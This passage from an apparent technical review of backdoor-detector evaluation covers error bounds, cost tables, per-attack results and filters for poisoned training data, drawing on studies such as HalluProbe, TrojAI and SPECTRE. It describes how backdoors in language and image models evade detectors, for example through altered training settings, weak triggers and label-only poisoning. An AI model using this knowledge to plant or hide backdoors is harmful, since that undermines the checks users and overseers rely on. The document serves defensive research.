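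The reported average detection rate of 97% is harder to interpret. Ge and colleagues compared different layers and entropy formulas on the same models, so the rate is optimistic if those comparisons guided the design. In one setting, their results table gives a competing method a precision of 1.000 and an F1 score of 0.500, even though it caught no backdoored models. Precision is undefined for a method that flags nothing, and F1 should be zero for a method that catches nothing. The two columns may actually hold the share of clean models passed and the accuracy. Either reading implies that EntropyScan raised no false alarms, but a table of the four counts, like the one for MIST, would have removed the ambiguity.

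All of these bounds assume that the test models are independent draws from the population the user cares about. The MIST results almost certainly cover only 40 distinct clean models, ten for each of four datasets. They list ten clean models for each of eight attacks on each dataset, but the false-alarm counts on a given dataset are the same for every attack, for all four detectors in the comparison. The table therefore uses 40 models, which give a bound of 7.2%. Treating the results as 320 independent verdicts would give 0.9%.

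Resampling can create the same false impression of precision. In one TrojAI study, the test team compared combinations of detectors on 1,000 random subsets of the same models. In round 3, combining all 17 detectors gave a cross-entropy of 0.148, against 0.149 for a selection of five, and the 95% interval for the average difference excluded zero. More subsets would narrow that interval further without adding any new models. Reese and colleagues conclude that the difference may not matter in practice.

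The 41 backdoored models in the Microsoft test also have limited variety. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 39 of them from five base models by changing the random seed and the fine-tuning method, and all 41 have the same trigger and output. The 76% lower bound therefore applies to models made in roughly this way.

### A test designed around its bounds

Bulut planned the test with these problems in mind. An earlier pilot had flagged 2 of 17 backdoored models and none of 21 clean ones, a result consistent with an FPR of up to 13%. For the new study, Bulut fixed the method, threshold and success criteria before building the test set.

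The method has two steps, neither of which requires knowing the trigger or running the fine-tuned model. First, a script compares the fine-tuned model's weights with those of the trusted original and writes a one-page summary of the words that the change affects most. In one case, every web address in the example tasks ended in "test", and the summary showed that fine-tuning had made "invalid" more likely in that position. Then a language model, GPT-6 Astra, reads the summary and the brief and gives a probability from 0 to 100 that the fine-tuned model does something relevant to security that the brief doesn't cover. The model is flagged if the probability is above 50.

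Bulut required a TPR of at least 75% and at most 9 false alarms among 320 clean models, which would put the upper bound on the FPR below 5%. Zero false alarms among 59 clean models would also put the bound below 5%, but a good detector could easily fail that test. A detector with a true FPR of 2.2% would have only a 27% chance of flagging none of the 59, but about an 83% chance of flagging 9 or fewer of the 320.

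The reviewer met both criteria. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, or 85%, with a 95% interval of 73% to 96%. Bulut calculated this interval by resampling whole seeds, because models built from the same random seed resemble each other. The reviewer also flagged 7 of the 320 clean models, or 2.2%, with an upper bound of 4.07%. No score in this part of the test fell between 21 and 59, so any threshold in that range would have given the same counts.

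Bulut also checked why the reviewer flagged models. When Bulut deleted the summary rows that showed the redirect, the reviewer flagged none of the 47 backdoored models, compared with 41 when Bulut deleted the same number of other rows. When the brief allowed the redirect, the reviewer flagged one. These large differences make it unlikely that the reviewer was reacting to something incidental. Another check was less informative than planned. The reviewer rarely flagged clean models whose training data contained the word "invalid" equally often, but only two of the 736 summaries of such models contained the word, so the check barely tested whether the word itself could cause a false flag.

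These results are for models in which fine-tuning had changed every layer's weights. Many developers instead train an adapter, a small set of added weights. The reviewer flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters and none of 48 clean ones. The lack of false positives is not evidence that it works on adapters, since a detector that never flags anything would also have none. The reviewer also did worse on most types of backdoor that Bulut had not designed the summary for. It caught 14 of 16 redirects to another new destination, but only 6 of 15 models that sent an extra request, none of 12 that changed a single character of the address, and 2 of 16 with harmful rules that another language model had proposed.

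The study also leaves open whether the language model is needed. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of its success rates on models it should flag and models it should pass, averaged 92.8% over several kinds of test. The host-word rule, a short script that reads the same summary, averaged 88.8%. The interval for the difference ran from −0.2 to 9.2 percentage points, so the script might be as good. The language model did raise fewer false alarms at the preset thresholds, 7 compared with the script's 26.

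A simple alternative did at least as well as the weight summary. Bulut ran the original and fine-tuned models on six example tasks, listed the words that fine-tuning had made more likely, and gave that list to the same reviewer. The reviewer then caught 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters. For the 47 models, the fair comparison uses only the eight on which the two approaches disagreed. The reviewer caught seven of these only with the word list and one only with the weight summary. If each disagreement were equally likely to favor either approach, a split at least this uneven would occur 7% of the time, so the result is suggestive at best. For the adapters, the split was 41 to none, which leaves little doubt that the word list worked better.

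Bulut reports all these limits, which makes the paper more useful. It gives good evidence that the method finds one kind of backdoor in one small model without many false alarms, and fairly good evidence that the method misses several other kinds.

### Error bars on the expected cost

Uncertainty about TPR and FPR makes the expected cost uncertain too. Suppose the error rates from these tests apply to the repository's 10,000 models, 1% of which are backdoored. The low end of each range below uses the favourable ends of the intervals for both error rates, and the high end uses the unfavourable ends. Costs are in units of one false alarm.

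| | Cost at k = 5 | Cost at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, best estimate | 61 | 1,220 |
| Microsoft's scanner, range | 25 to 2,158 | 493 to 4,433 |
| Bulut's reviewer, best estimate | 291 | 1,706 |
| Bulut's reviewer, range | 122 to 538 | 502 to 3,103 |
| Passing every model | 500 | 10,000 |

The two detectors look for different backdoors, so the table can't be used to judge which is better. It does show that a best estimate from a small test is unreliable. At k = 5, the scanner appears to cost about an eighth as much as passing every model unchecked, but it could cost four times as much. Its precision in the repository could be anywhere from about 4% to 100%. The ranges are somewhat pessimistic, because both error rates are unlikely to be at their worst together. At k = 100, both detectors cost less than passing every model unchecked, even at the unfavourable end of their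 ranges.

The calculation also shows whether to add clean or backdoored test models. In this repository, a rise of one percentage point in FPR adds 99 false alarms, while a drop of one percentage point in TPR adds one missed backdoor, which costs k. Uncertainty about the FPR therefore costs more per percentage point when k is below 99, or below 999 at 0.1% prevalence. Yet the Microsoft test had three times as many backdoored models as clean ones. If it had included 83 more clean models, for a total of 96, and the scanner had raised no false alarms on them, the top of the scanner's cost range at k = 5 would have fallen from 2,158 to about 424, which is less than the cost of having no detector.

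## Breaking results down by attack and allowing for an attacker who adapts

Confidence bounds allow for bad luck in the choice of test models, but they are valid only if the defender faces the same mix of backdoors as the test. An attacker has no reason to keep to that mix. Suppose detector D catches every backdoor planted by three of the attacks in a test but only 20% of those planted by a fourth. If the test contains equal numbers of backdoors from each attack, D's recall is 80%. An attacker who knows about the gap will use only the fourth attack, so recall will fall to 20%.

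### Cost under a mix of attacks

The cost formula extends easily to several attacks. Let sᵢ be the share of backdoored models made with attack i, and kᵢ the cost of missing one of them, measured in false alarms. The expected cost per model is

expected cost = (1 − prevalence) × FPR + prevalence × Σ sᵢ × (1 − TPRᵢ) × kᵢ.

If the attacker chooses the shares, the sum is largest when every backdoor comes from the single attack with the highest value of (1 − TPRᵢ) × kᵢ. This gives

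worst-case cost = (1 − prevalence) × FPR + prevalence × max[(1 − TPRᵢ) × kᵢ].

Compare D with another hypothetical detector, E, which catches 75% of the backdoors from each of the four attacks. Both have an FPR of 1%. For the repository's 10,000 models, with 1% backdoored and k = 100 for every attack, the costs are:

| | Even mix of four attacks | Fourth attack only |
|---|---|---|
| Detector D | 2,099 | 8,099 |
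| Detector E | 2,599 | 2,599 |

D is cheaper as long as the fourth attack accounts for less than about 31% of the backdoors.

An attack with higher recall can still cost more than one with lower recall. If a detector catches 20% of the backdoors from an attack with k = 10, the average cost per backdoor is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it catches 90% of the backdoors from an attack with k = 500, the average is 0.1 × 500 = 50.

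### Six detectors against six attacks

*HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports the full counts for each attack, which few papers do. Its detector checks models that describe images. Training on poisoned data makes the attacker's target word more likely to appear even without the trigger. HalluProbe adds noise to 100 ordinary images and amplifies the model's tendency to hallucinate, or produce words that the image doesn't support. One backdoored model described both a skier and a tennis player as dogs. The score is the gap in frequency between the two most common hallucinated words, and the detector flags any model that scores above 0.023.

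Guo and colleagues tested HalluProbe and five older methods on three open models. For each model and attack, they used 24 backdoored and 24 clean versions. Each entry in the table is the number of backdoored versions caught out of 72, the total across the three models.

| | BadNet | VL-Trojan | Color backdoor | VLOOD | BadToken | MTAttack | All (of 432) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluProbe | 71 | 68 | 61 | 71 | 66 | 68 | 405 |
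| BYE | 68 | 67 | 24 | 66 | 61 | 58 | 344 |
| ToT | 71 | 66 | 47 | 42 | 56 | 56 | 338 |
| STRIP | 70 | 25 | 16 | 25 | 65 | 66 | 267 |
| TCAP | 68 | 65 | 32 | 29 | 8 | 62 | 264 |
| NC | 70 | 42 | 18 | 39 | 26 | 20 | 215 |

Every method catches nearly all the BadNet backdoors, which use a simple patch as the trigger, so a test with only that attack would have shown little difference between them. STRIP and TCAP have almost the same overall recall, 62% and 61%, but STRIP catches 65 of the 72 BadToken backdoors and TCAP catches 8. STRIP fails mainly on VL-Trojan, Color backdoor and VLOOD. NC misses most of the Color backdoor, BadToken and MTAttack models. BYE's one serious gap is Color backdoor. BYE checks for unusual attention to one region of the image, and a trigger that recolours the whole image probably has no such region.

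As with MIST, the false-alarm counts are the same for every attack, so there are almost certainly only 72 distinct clean models. HalluProbe flagged 5 of them, BYE 8, ToT 10, TCAP 11, NC 12 and STRIP 13. HalluProbe's FPR is therefore about 7%, with an upper bound of 14%.

If these rates held in the repository, with k = 100, passing every model would cost roughly 10,000 and rejecting every model would cost roughly 9,900.

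| | Even mix of six attacks | Worst of the six |
|---|---|---|
| HalluProbe | 1,300 | 2,200 |
| BYE | 3,100 | 7,800 |
| ToT | 3,600 | 5,500 |
| TCAP | 5,400 | 10,400 |
| STRIP | 5,600 | 9,600 |
| NC | 6,700 | 9,200 |

BYE has a lower cost than ToT on the even mix but a much higher cost in the worst case. On the even mix, TCAP's cost is roughly half that of having no detector, but against BadToken alone, TCAP is worse than having none.

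The comparison is not entirely fair to the older methods. BYE and TCAP look for poisoned training examples, and STRIP and ToT judge live inputs, so Guo and colleagues had to convert these methods' outputs into scores for whole models. They also set every method's threshold on BadNet models and kept it fixed. This is sound practice, but some of the failures on other attacks may come from the threshold rather than the scores. They report a check of this only for HalluProbe, on one of the three models, where setting the threshold on a different attack changed its accuracy by at most about four percentage points.

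Chance also makes the worst result look worse than it is. If a detector truly caught 90% of the backdoors from each of six attacks, and the evaluator tested 24 models per attack, the lowest of the six measured rates would average about 82%. An evaluator can correct for this by retesting the attack with the lowest rate on new models. TCAP's result on BadToken is too extreme for chance to explain, and it recurs in all three models, where TCAP caught 2, 5 and 1 out of 24.

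HalluProbe's own worst case, 61 of 72, is good. But all six attacks came from earlier work, so none was designed to evade it. The result therefore applies to an attacker who picks from existing attacks, but may not hold if the attacker studies HalluProbe and designs a new one. Guo and colleagues also left out attacks that poison the data without changing any labels, and suggest that checking live inputs may work better against those.

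### The same attack, planted differently

Even a separate result for each attack can hide a weakness if the evaluator planted every backdoor with the usual training settings. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested three detectors for this problem. PICCOLO and DBS use trigger inversion, and the third, a weight classifier, uses weight analysis. On 140 sentiment classifiers from the TrojAI programme, half of them backdoored, the detectors did fairly well:

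| | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models passed |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 96% |
| DBS | 69% | 83% |
| Weight classifier | 69% | 100% |

Yan and colleagues then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa, a small language model, for two tasks and with three forms of trigger. They trained one set of models on the poisoned data with default settings, another more intensively, and a third less intensively. The backdoors had average success rates of at least 74% in every setting, and accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed.

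Both departures from the default made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 comparisons, which covered two tasks, three triggers and three detectors. In the most extreme case, the weight classifier's detection rate on hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%. The classifier had learned from models made with typical settings, and the weights of the altered models looked quite different. No single change was the most effective against every detector, so a test that varied the settings in only one direction would have missed some of the weaknesses.

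The count of 12 may understate the problem. On the sentiment task, PICCOLO caught almost none of the backdoors planted with default settings, so its detection rate could hardly fall further. PICCOLO had caught 81% of TrojAI's backdoored sentiment classifiers, but that high rate did not carry over to another set of models with the same kind of task.

The experiment covers only one small model and simple classification tasks. Its main results include only backdoored models, so they do not show whether the detectors' scores stopped separating backdoored models from clean ones or merely fell below a fixed threshold, which recalibration might correct. Still, TrojAI's evidence points in the same direction as the experiment. Reese and colleagues found that many of the programme's detectors were robust to changes in architecture and source data but extremely sensitive to training settings and trigger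 characteristics. Bulut's weight-reading method had similar gaps on backdoors it was not designed to detect.

Yan and colleagues suggest training detectors on backdoors planted with a wider range of settings. An evaluator can also vary the settings within each attack during testing and report the results for each setting separately. The evaluator should keep some settings out of the detector's training data, or the test will show only that the detector has learned the new range.

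### Backdoors that work only some of the time

Benchmarks usually leave out backdoors with a low attack success rate (ASR), because a trigger that often fails looks like a failed attack. One of TrojAI's test teams examined models that the programme had excluded for this reason. In a round on question answering, the official backdoored models had to score above 0.75 on a measure of how well the trigger worked, while the excluded ones mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The team ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on the excluded models, and the median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

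Results differed in a later round on large language models, where every trigger in the official models had to have an ASR above 95%. Four teams' best detectors each had a ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the official test set. On a set of 12 models with weaker backdoors, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop shows that a detector with a perfect score on strong backdoors can still fail to detect weaker ones reliably.

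Whether missing a weak backdoor should count less than missing a strong one depends on how often the attacker can try it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − ASR)ⁿ, where ASR is the attack success rate.

| Attempts | ASR of 20% | ASR of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 95% |
| 5 | 67% | almost 100% |
| 20 | 99% | almost 100% |

An attacker who gets only one attempt, perhaps because a failure would reveal the attack, benefits about a fifth as much from the weak backdoor as from the stronger one, so k for the weak backdoor can reasonably be set at about a fifth of the usual value. With 20 unnoticed attempts, the two backdoors are almost equally dangerous and should have almost the same k. Reese and colleagues make a similar point about models that receive the trigger many times or have many users. They add that a weak backdoor may need fewer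 poisoned examples, which could make it harder to notice.

Excluding weak backdoors from a benchmark therefore amounts to assuming that attackers get only a few tries. That may be true of a system that approves large payments and sends failures to a human, but it is unlikely for a public chatbot.

### Attackers who respond to inspection

The calculations so far have treated prevalence as a property of the place where the detector is used. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) does the same for network intrusions. Its example is a simulated air force network with 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions. With a miss 500 times as costly as a false alarm, the best setting for one detector had a TPR of 72% and an FPR of 0.015%. If intrusions made up more than 0.71% of sessions, treating every session as an intrusion would have a lower expected cost. If they made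 up fewer than about one in 15 million, ignoring every alarm would have a lower expected cost.

This method works if the intrusion rate stays the same after the detector is installed. But people choose whether to attack, and an effective detector can change that choice. Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Mishra (2002), in *Optimal Design of Information Technology Security Architecture*, treat the hacking rate as a result of the model rather than an input. A hacker gains something from breaking in and faces a penalty if caught, while the firm pays for each investigation. In one possible outcome, the firm investigates just enough of the alarms that a hacker can expect neither to gain nor to lose by hacking. In that case, changing the detector changes how often people hack.

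In *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture*, Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2005) conclude that an intrusion detection system benefits a firm only if its detection rate is above a critical value, which depends on the hacker's gains and costs. Most of the benefit then comes from deterring attacks rather than catching more of them. Below the critical value, the firm can be worse off than with no detector, unless it sets the detector's threshold with hackers' responses in mind.

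A simplified version for backdoors shows how this works. Suppose an attacker gains G if a backdoored model gets through, loses P if caught, and spends C on making the model. If r is the chance of being caught, the attack is worthwhile when

r < (G − C) / (G + P).

Suppose the gain is $10,000 and the cost is $500. A supplier who would lose $20,000 in future business if caught has a critical value of 32%. An anonymous uploader who would lose nothing if caught has a critical value of 95%. Detectors A and B, with recalls of 70% and 90%, would both deter the supplier, but neither would deter the uploader. The uploader can also keep trying. If B's misses are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 different backdoored models gets past it.

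Deterrence depends on the detector's recall against the attacker's best option. D's pooled recall of 80% is well above the supplier's critical value, but a supplier who knows about the fourth attack faces only a 20% chance of being caught using it, so the attack is still worthwhile.

Deterrence also changes how an evaluator should read results from actual use. Suppose B discourages most attackers, so the repository receives 20 backdoored models instead of 100. With k = 100, the total cost falls from 1,990 to about 1,200. But B's precision also falls, from 8.3% to 1.8%, and a reviewer who looked only at the flagged models might conclude that B had become useless.

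These models are theoretical, so they don't show how real attackers behave. They also require information that is hard to get. *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2003) found that firms usually have lower costs if they allow for hackers' responses, because assuming a fixed attack rate often leads to a detector that is too strict or too lenient. But the paper acknowledges that an attack rate is easier to estimate than a hacker's gains and losses. This is less of an advantage for backdoors, because nobody has a good estimate of their prevalence either.

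*Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, a reply to later work by the same two researchers, argues that ordinary decision analysis can often handle strategic opponents just as well. The repository can apply this by estimating prevalence separately for each detector it might adopt, accounting for who would be deterred, and using those estimates in the usual cost formula.

### How pessimistic to be

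Worst-case results are worth reporting because attackers can look for the worst case. *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, 2006) assumes that an attacker knows everything the evaluator knows, including the detector's ROC curve and the chosen threshold. Such an attacker can change the prevalence by attacking more or less often, lower the TPR with new attacks, and raise the FPR with harmless inputs designed to set off alarms.

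The objection is that a worst-case analysis without limits makes every detector look useless. Yan and colleagues cite proofs that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected. Against such a backdoor, a detector does no better than flagging models at random, so its TPR equals its FPR. With k = 100 and 1% prevalence, A's errors would cost 9,999 and B's 9,990, almost the same as having no detector. These figures don't help us choose between A and B, even though both catch many of the backdoors that less capable attackers would plant.

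Letting the attacker choose any prevalence is just as unhelpful. To limit the worst possible cost at k = 100, the repository would have to run B and also randomly reject about 91% of the models that B passes. The cost would then be about 9,200 at any prevalence, compared with 1,990 for B alone at 1% prevalence. The repository would be rejecting nearly all clean models in case nearly all models were backdoored.

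Cárdenas and colleagues avoid this by limiting how far the attacker can push each quantity. The evaluator chooses a plausible range for prevalence, a share β of detectable attacks that will now escape, and a share α of normal events that will now cause false alarms. The adjusted rates are

TPR′ = TPR × (1 − β) and FPR′ = α + FPR × (1 − α).

Cárdenas and colleagues tried this on old network data with a simple detector that flags programs started with unusually long inputs. Using two weeks of data, they chose the threshold with the lowest cost, 283 per 10,000 program runs. On three other weeks, the same threshold cost 693, even though attacks were rarer. They then chose a threshold by its worst-case cost, assuming among other things that 10% of attacks would escape. The predicted worst case was 519, and the actual cost in the other three weeks was 273, less than half the cost of the first threshold.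 No attacker was adapting to the detector in this experiment. The data differed between periods, so the result supports leaving a margin of safety more than it supports any particular model of attackers. They also warn that if the pessimistic scenario never happens, the user may have chosen a worse threshold than necessary.

For backdoor detectors, a sensible limit is a published list of attacks shown to work, including variations in how they are planted. The result is then the worst case among the attacks tested and doesn't guarantee performance against new ones. An evaluator who reports this worst case alongside the result for the even mix can also report how common the attack a detector handles worst must be before another detector becomes the better choice. For example, with k = 100 and 1% prevalence, BYE has a lower cost than ToT as long as Color backdoor makes up less than about 27%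 of the backdoors and the other five attacks are equally common. Of these two detectors, ToT is the better choice for a user who expects attackers to read the results, while BYE might be reasonable for one who mainly expects old backdoored models copied from elsewhere.

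## Judging detectors that filter training data or live inputs

A single error hardly matters when a detector filters training data, whereas a miss or false alarm about a whole model does harm by itself. Deleting one clean image out of 50,000 makes no measurable difference to the trained model, and one poisoned image left behind will rarely plant a working backdoor. The harm comes from all the errors together. To measure it, an evaluator has to train a model on the remaining data, then check how often the trigger still works and how much accuracy the model has lost on clean inputs.

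Evaluating a training-data filter requires measuring both the attack success rate and the trained model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, tested CASCADE, a two-stage filter for the image–caption pairs used to train CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. Against one attack, WaNet, the first stage alone and the full filter both cut the attack success rate from 99% to zero. But the model trained on the first stage's selection classified only 33% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 60% for the full filter. The first stage had discarded too many good pairs, which the attack success rate does not measure.

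### From scores to deletions

In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam study FLIP, an attack that changes only the labels of training images. The attacker first trains models on a conventionally poisoned copy of the data, in which some images carry both the trigger and the wrong label, and records how these models develop. The attacker then searches for labels that would make a model trained on the untouched images develop in the same way, and changes the labels for which this search most strongly favours a wrong class.

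The test used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. Changing 1,500 labels, or 3%, made the trained model classify 99.7% of truck pictures containing the trigger as deer, even though no training picture contained it.

A detector can give each training example a score, but someone still has to decide which examples to delete. Dey and Islam use three rules:

- **A fixed threshold** deletes every example that scores above a preset value. For instance, it might delete an image if more than half of the most similar images have a different label. The number of deletions depends on the data.
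- **A fixed number** deletes the highest-scoring examples in the whole dataset. This makes comparisons fair, because every detector deletes equally many.
- **A fixed share of each class** deletes, say, the top 20% within every class. It suits detectors such as SPECTRE, whose scores are not comparable between classes, but it deletes just as much from classes that contain no poison.

A badly chosen size limit can stop a filter from catching any poison. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, tested a method that splits each class into two clusters and flags the smaller one if it makes up at most 35% of the class. The method caught 96% of the poison when 5% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, but none when 10% was poisoned, and the backdoor then worked 97% of the time. The larger attack had added about 5,000 images to a class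 of 5,000, so poison made up about half the class, and the 35% limit probably stopped the method from flagging it.

### Retraining as the test

Dey and Islam compared SPECTRE, the defence that FLIP's creators recommend, with their own audit by retraining the same kind of classifier from scratch on the images that each filter kept. SPECTRE looks for outliers among the internal features of a model trained on the suspect labels. The audit takes its features from DINOv2, a public image model that doesn't use those labels. It averages the features of each class and gives an image a high score if the image's features resemble another class's average more than its own class's.

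| | Images deleted | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, no filter | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer, audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat, no filter | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

SPECTRE deleted 20% of every class, while the audit deleted about 6% of the images. On the truck pair, both filters stopped the attack, but SPECTRE deleted 7,000 more images than the audit, with a loss of 1.3 percentage points of accuracy. Of the 10,000 images SPECTRE deleted, 8,555 were clean. The audit could catch 90% of the changed labels while deleting only 69 clean images.

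Neither filter removed the backdoor on the dog pair. A filter could reasonably lower the attack success rate there to about 6% at best, because even a model trained on correct labels mistakes about 6% of triggered dogs for cats.

The audit's advantage seems to come mainly from the source of its features. Dey and Islam ran a simple check on the dog pair, testing whether each image's label agreed with those of its nearest neighbours. With the poisoned model's features, the check had a ROC-AUC of 0.546, barely better than guessing. It reached 0.967 with DINOv2's features and 0.995 with features from the same kind of classifier trained on correct labels. The poisoned model had learned to fit the wrong labels, so the check could barely detect them from its features.

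The comparison is less one-sided if SPECTRE is given the class the attacker targeted. On the dog pair, it could then catch 83% of the poison while wrongly flagging 1,739 clean images, compared with 90% and 2,082 for the audit. The audit may also do worse on medical scans or satellite images than on CIFAR-10, whose everyday objects DINOv2 recognises very well.

### When the higher ROC-AUC leaves the worse model

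Choosing a filter by ROC-AUC would have been a mistake on the dog pair. The table below compares five filters that each used DINOv2's features and deleted 2,728 images. It also gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Confident Learning is an established method for finding mislabelled data.

| Filter | ROC-AUC | AUPRC | Attack success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour similarity | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
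| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |
| Class averages | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| Class averages without outliers (the audit) | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |

The two filters with the lowest ROC-AUC produced by far the safest models. Confident Learning had a higher ROC-AUC than the audit, but attack success after its filtering was 2.6 times as high. It also had the higher ROC-AUC in the car-to-truck attack (0.961 versus 0.959), where Dey and Islam report that attack success was again more than twice as high.

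These reversals occur because each filter deletes only about the top 5% of its ranking, while ROC-AUC also depends on the order of the other 95%. AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the ranking and separated the good filters from the poor ones here, but it can't safely replace retraining either. On the truck pair, Confident Learning and the neighbour-disagreement check had similar AUPRCs, 0.584 and 0.614, but left attack success rates of 51.3% and 8.6%.

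Some of the smaller reversals may be due to chance. Neighbour similarity beat neighbour disagreement on both ranking measures but left an attack success rate about three points higher on each pair. The audit's result on the dog pair had a standard deviation of 2.5 points between training runs, so a three-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

### Why deleting more poison can stop helping

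A backdoor's strength depends on how much poison remains, and a large relative gain in recall can produce a much smaller relative reduction in that amount. In another experiment, Dey and Islam let the attacker choose label changes that their audit would not find suspicious. With 5% of the data deleted, the audit caught 28% of these changes and the neighbour check caught 45%. The neighbour check's recall was 1.6 times as high, but it still left 55% of the poison, compared with 72% for the audit. The attack success rate was 24.2% after the audit and 22.2% after the neighbour check, a difference too small to distinguish with three training runs.

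Removing most of the poison may not help if a small amount is enough for the attack. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, poisoned the training data of models that describe Python functions in words. Without a filter, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, whether 1%, 5% or 10% of the data was poisoned. A filter that caught about 90% of the poison, reducing it from 10% of the data to 1%, might therefore achieve nothing. Poisoned examples may also differ in strength, in which case a filter that mainly catches the weak ones will have good recall but little effect.

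Le and colleagues propose judging a filter by what it keeps. Their measure is the negative predictive value (NPV):

NPV = clean examples kept / all examples kept.

Suppose a filter deletes 10,000 of 100,000 examples and catches 90% of the poison. If 10,000 examples were poisoned, 1,000 of the remaining 90,000 are poisoned, and NPV is 98.9%. If only 1,000 were poisoned, 100 poisoned examples remain, and NPV is 99.9%. Recall is 90% in both cases, but the first filtered dataset contains ten times as much poison as the second.

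To test the measure, they ran spectral signatures, a method that flags examples with unusual internal features, in 28 configurations against nine attacks. They retrained a model after each of the 252 runs and checked how well recall and NPV ranked the runs by the attack's remaining success rate. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation to the outcome.

| Rank correlation with the defence's success | Recall | NPV |
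|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.311 | 0.761 |
| Kendall | 0.255 | 0.614 |

NPV did much better than recall overall, but part of its advantage comes from mixing attacks of different sizes. If the amount of poison and the number of deletions are fixed, each extra poisoned example caught raises both recall and NPV, so the two measures rank filters identically. Among the runs with 1% poison, their Spearman correlations were almost equal, at 0.863 for recall and 0.871 for NPV. At 5% and 10% poison, NPV's correlation was about 0.57 and recall's was close to zero. That gap is hard to explain, because the runs at each poisoning rate deleted either 10% or 15% of the data, and this difference is too small to separate the two measures much.

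NPV also doesn't show whether a particular backdoor survived. In the best runs with 5% poison and 15% of the data deleted, the kept data contained 0.17% poison when the trigger was always the same piece of code, and 0.33% when it was adapted to each function. The fixed trigger still worked 28% of the time, while the adapted one never worked, even though about twice as much of its poison remained. NPV is therefore best used to pick a few promising filter settings from a long list before retraining on the data they keep.

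### What a defence costs when nothing is poisoned

Accuracy lost after a defence is not necessarily the price of removing a backdoor, since the defence might harm any model. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, separate the two by training a twin of each backdoored model with the same settings and random seed but almost no poison. They apply the same defence to both models and call the accuracy that the twin loses the tare, after the weight of an empty container that a scale subtracts. Then

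reported cost = tare + difference due to poisoning.

The methods tested repair a finished model. The table gives average losses in percentage points for a simple patch trigger. Fine-tuning trains the model further on clean data, and SAU and I-BAU are methods for unlearning backdoors.

| Defence | Reported cost (backdoored model) | Tare (twin) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
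| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |

The backdoored models started about two points less accurate than their twins, so they had less accuracy to lose. The negative differences therefore don't mean that poisoning made the defences less harmful in any useful sense, and Xu and colleagues don't treat the difference as the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor.

A twin can also show that an apparent gain is false. In BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark, fine-tuning and similar defences appeared to improve accuracy under the WaNet attack. The benchmark's settings for that attack never lowered the learning rate, so the models were under-trained and almost any further training helped. The twins also gained an average of 1.84 points across three defences. When Xu and colleagues corrected the learning-rate schedule, the twins lost 0.78 points instead.

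The tare matters most when backdoors are rare, because most of the models that a user repairs will then be clean. If a model has a probability q of being backdoored, the expected loss of accuracy is

(1 − q) × tare + q × reported cost.

At q = 10%, the loss is 0.22 points for fine-tuning and 2.57 for SAU. Testing only backdoored models would give losses of 1.01 and 1.39, making the two defences look much more alike.

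The same control should work for data filters, although Xu and colleagues did not test any. An evaluator would run the filter on an unpoisoned copy of the dataset and train a model on the data it keeps. SPECTRE's results show why this is useful. On the truck pair, SPECTRE seemed to raise accuracy from 89.5% to 90.9%, but a model trained on correct labels reached 92.6%. On an unpoisoned dataset, SPECTRE's removal rule would still delete 10,000 good images.

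Tamang ran the first half of this control with the clustering method. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, the method flagged no images in three of five runs, but it flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of the images in the other two. A single control run could therefore have missed these false positives. The false positive rate can be measured when nothing is poisoned, although TPR and ROC-AUC are undefined.

### Requiring a filter to catch everything

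Some papers report the FPR at 100% TPR, which is the share of clean examples that a filter flags when its threshold is just low enough to catch every poisoned one. Chen and colleagues report it alongside ROC-AUC, and the two metrics can rank filters in opposite orders. The table compares two older filters for image–caption pairs. CLIPScore flags captions that match their images poorly, and DAO flags pairs with unusually sparse neighbourhoods.

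| Attack | CLIPScore: ROC-AUC | CLIPScore: FPR at 100% TPR | DAO: ROC-AUC | DAO: FPR at 100% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan | 0.997 | 32.7% | 0.968 | 5.5% |
| WaNet | 0.994 | 49.0% | 0.956 | 7.3% |
| SIG | 0.997 | 51.6% | 0.961 | 5.6% |

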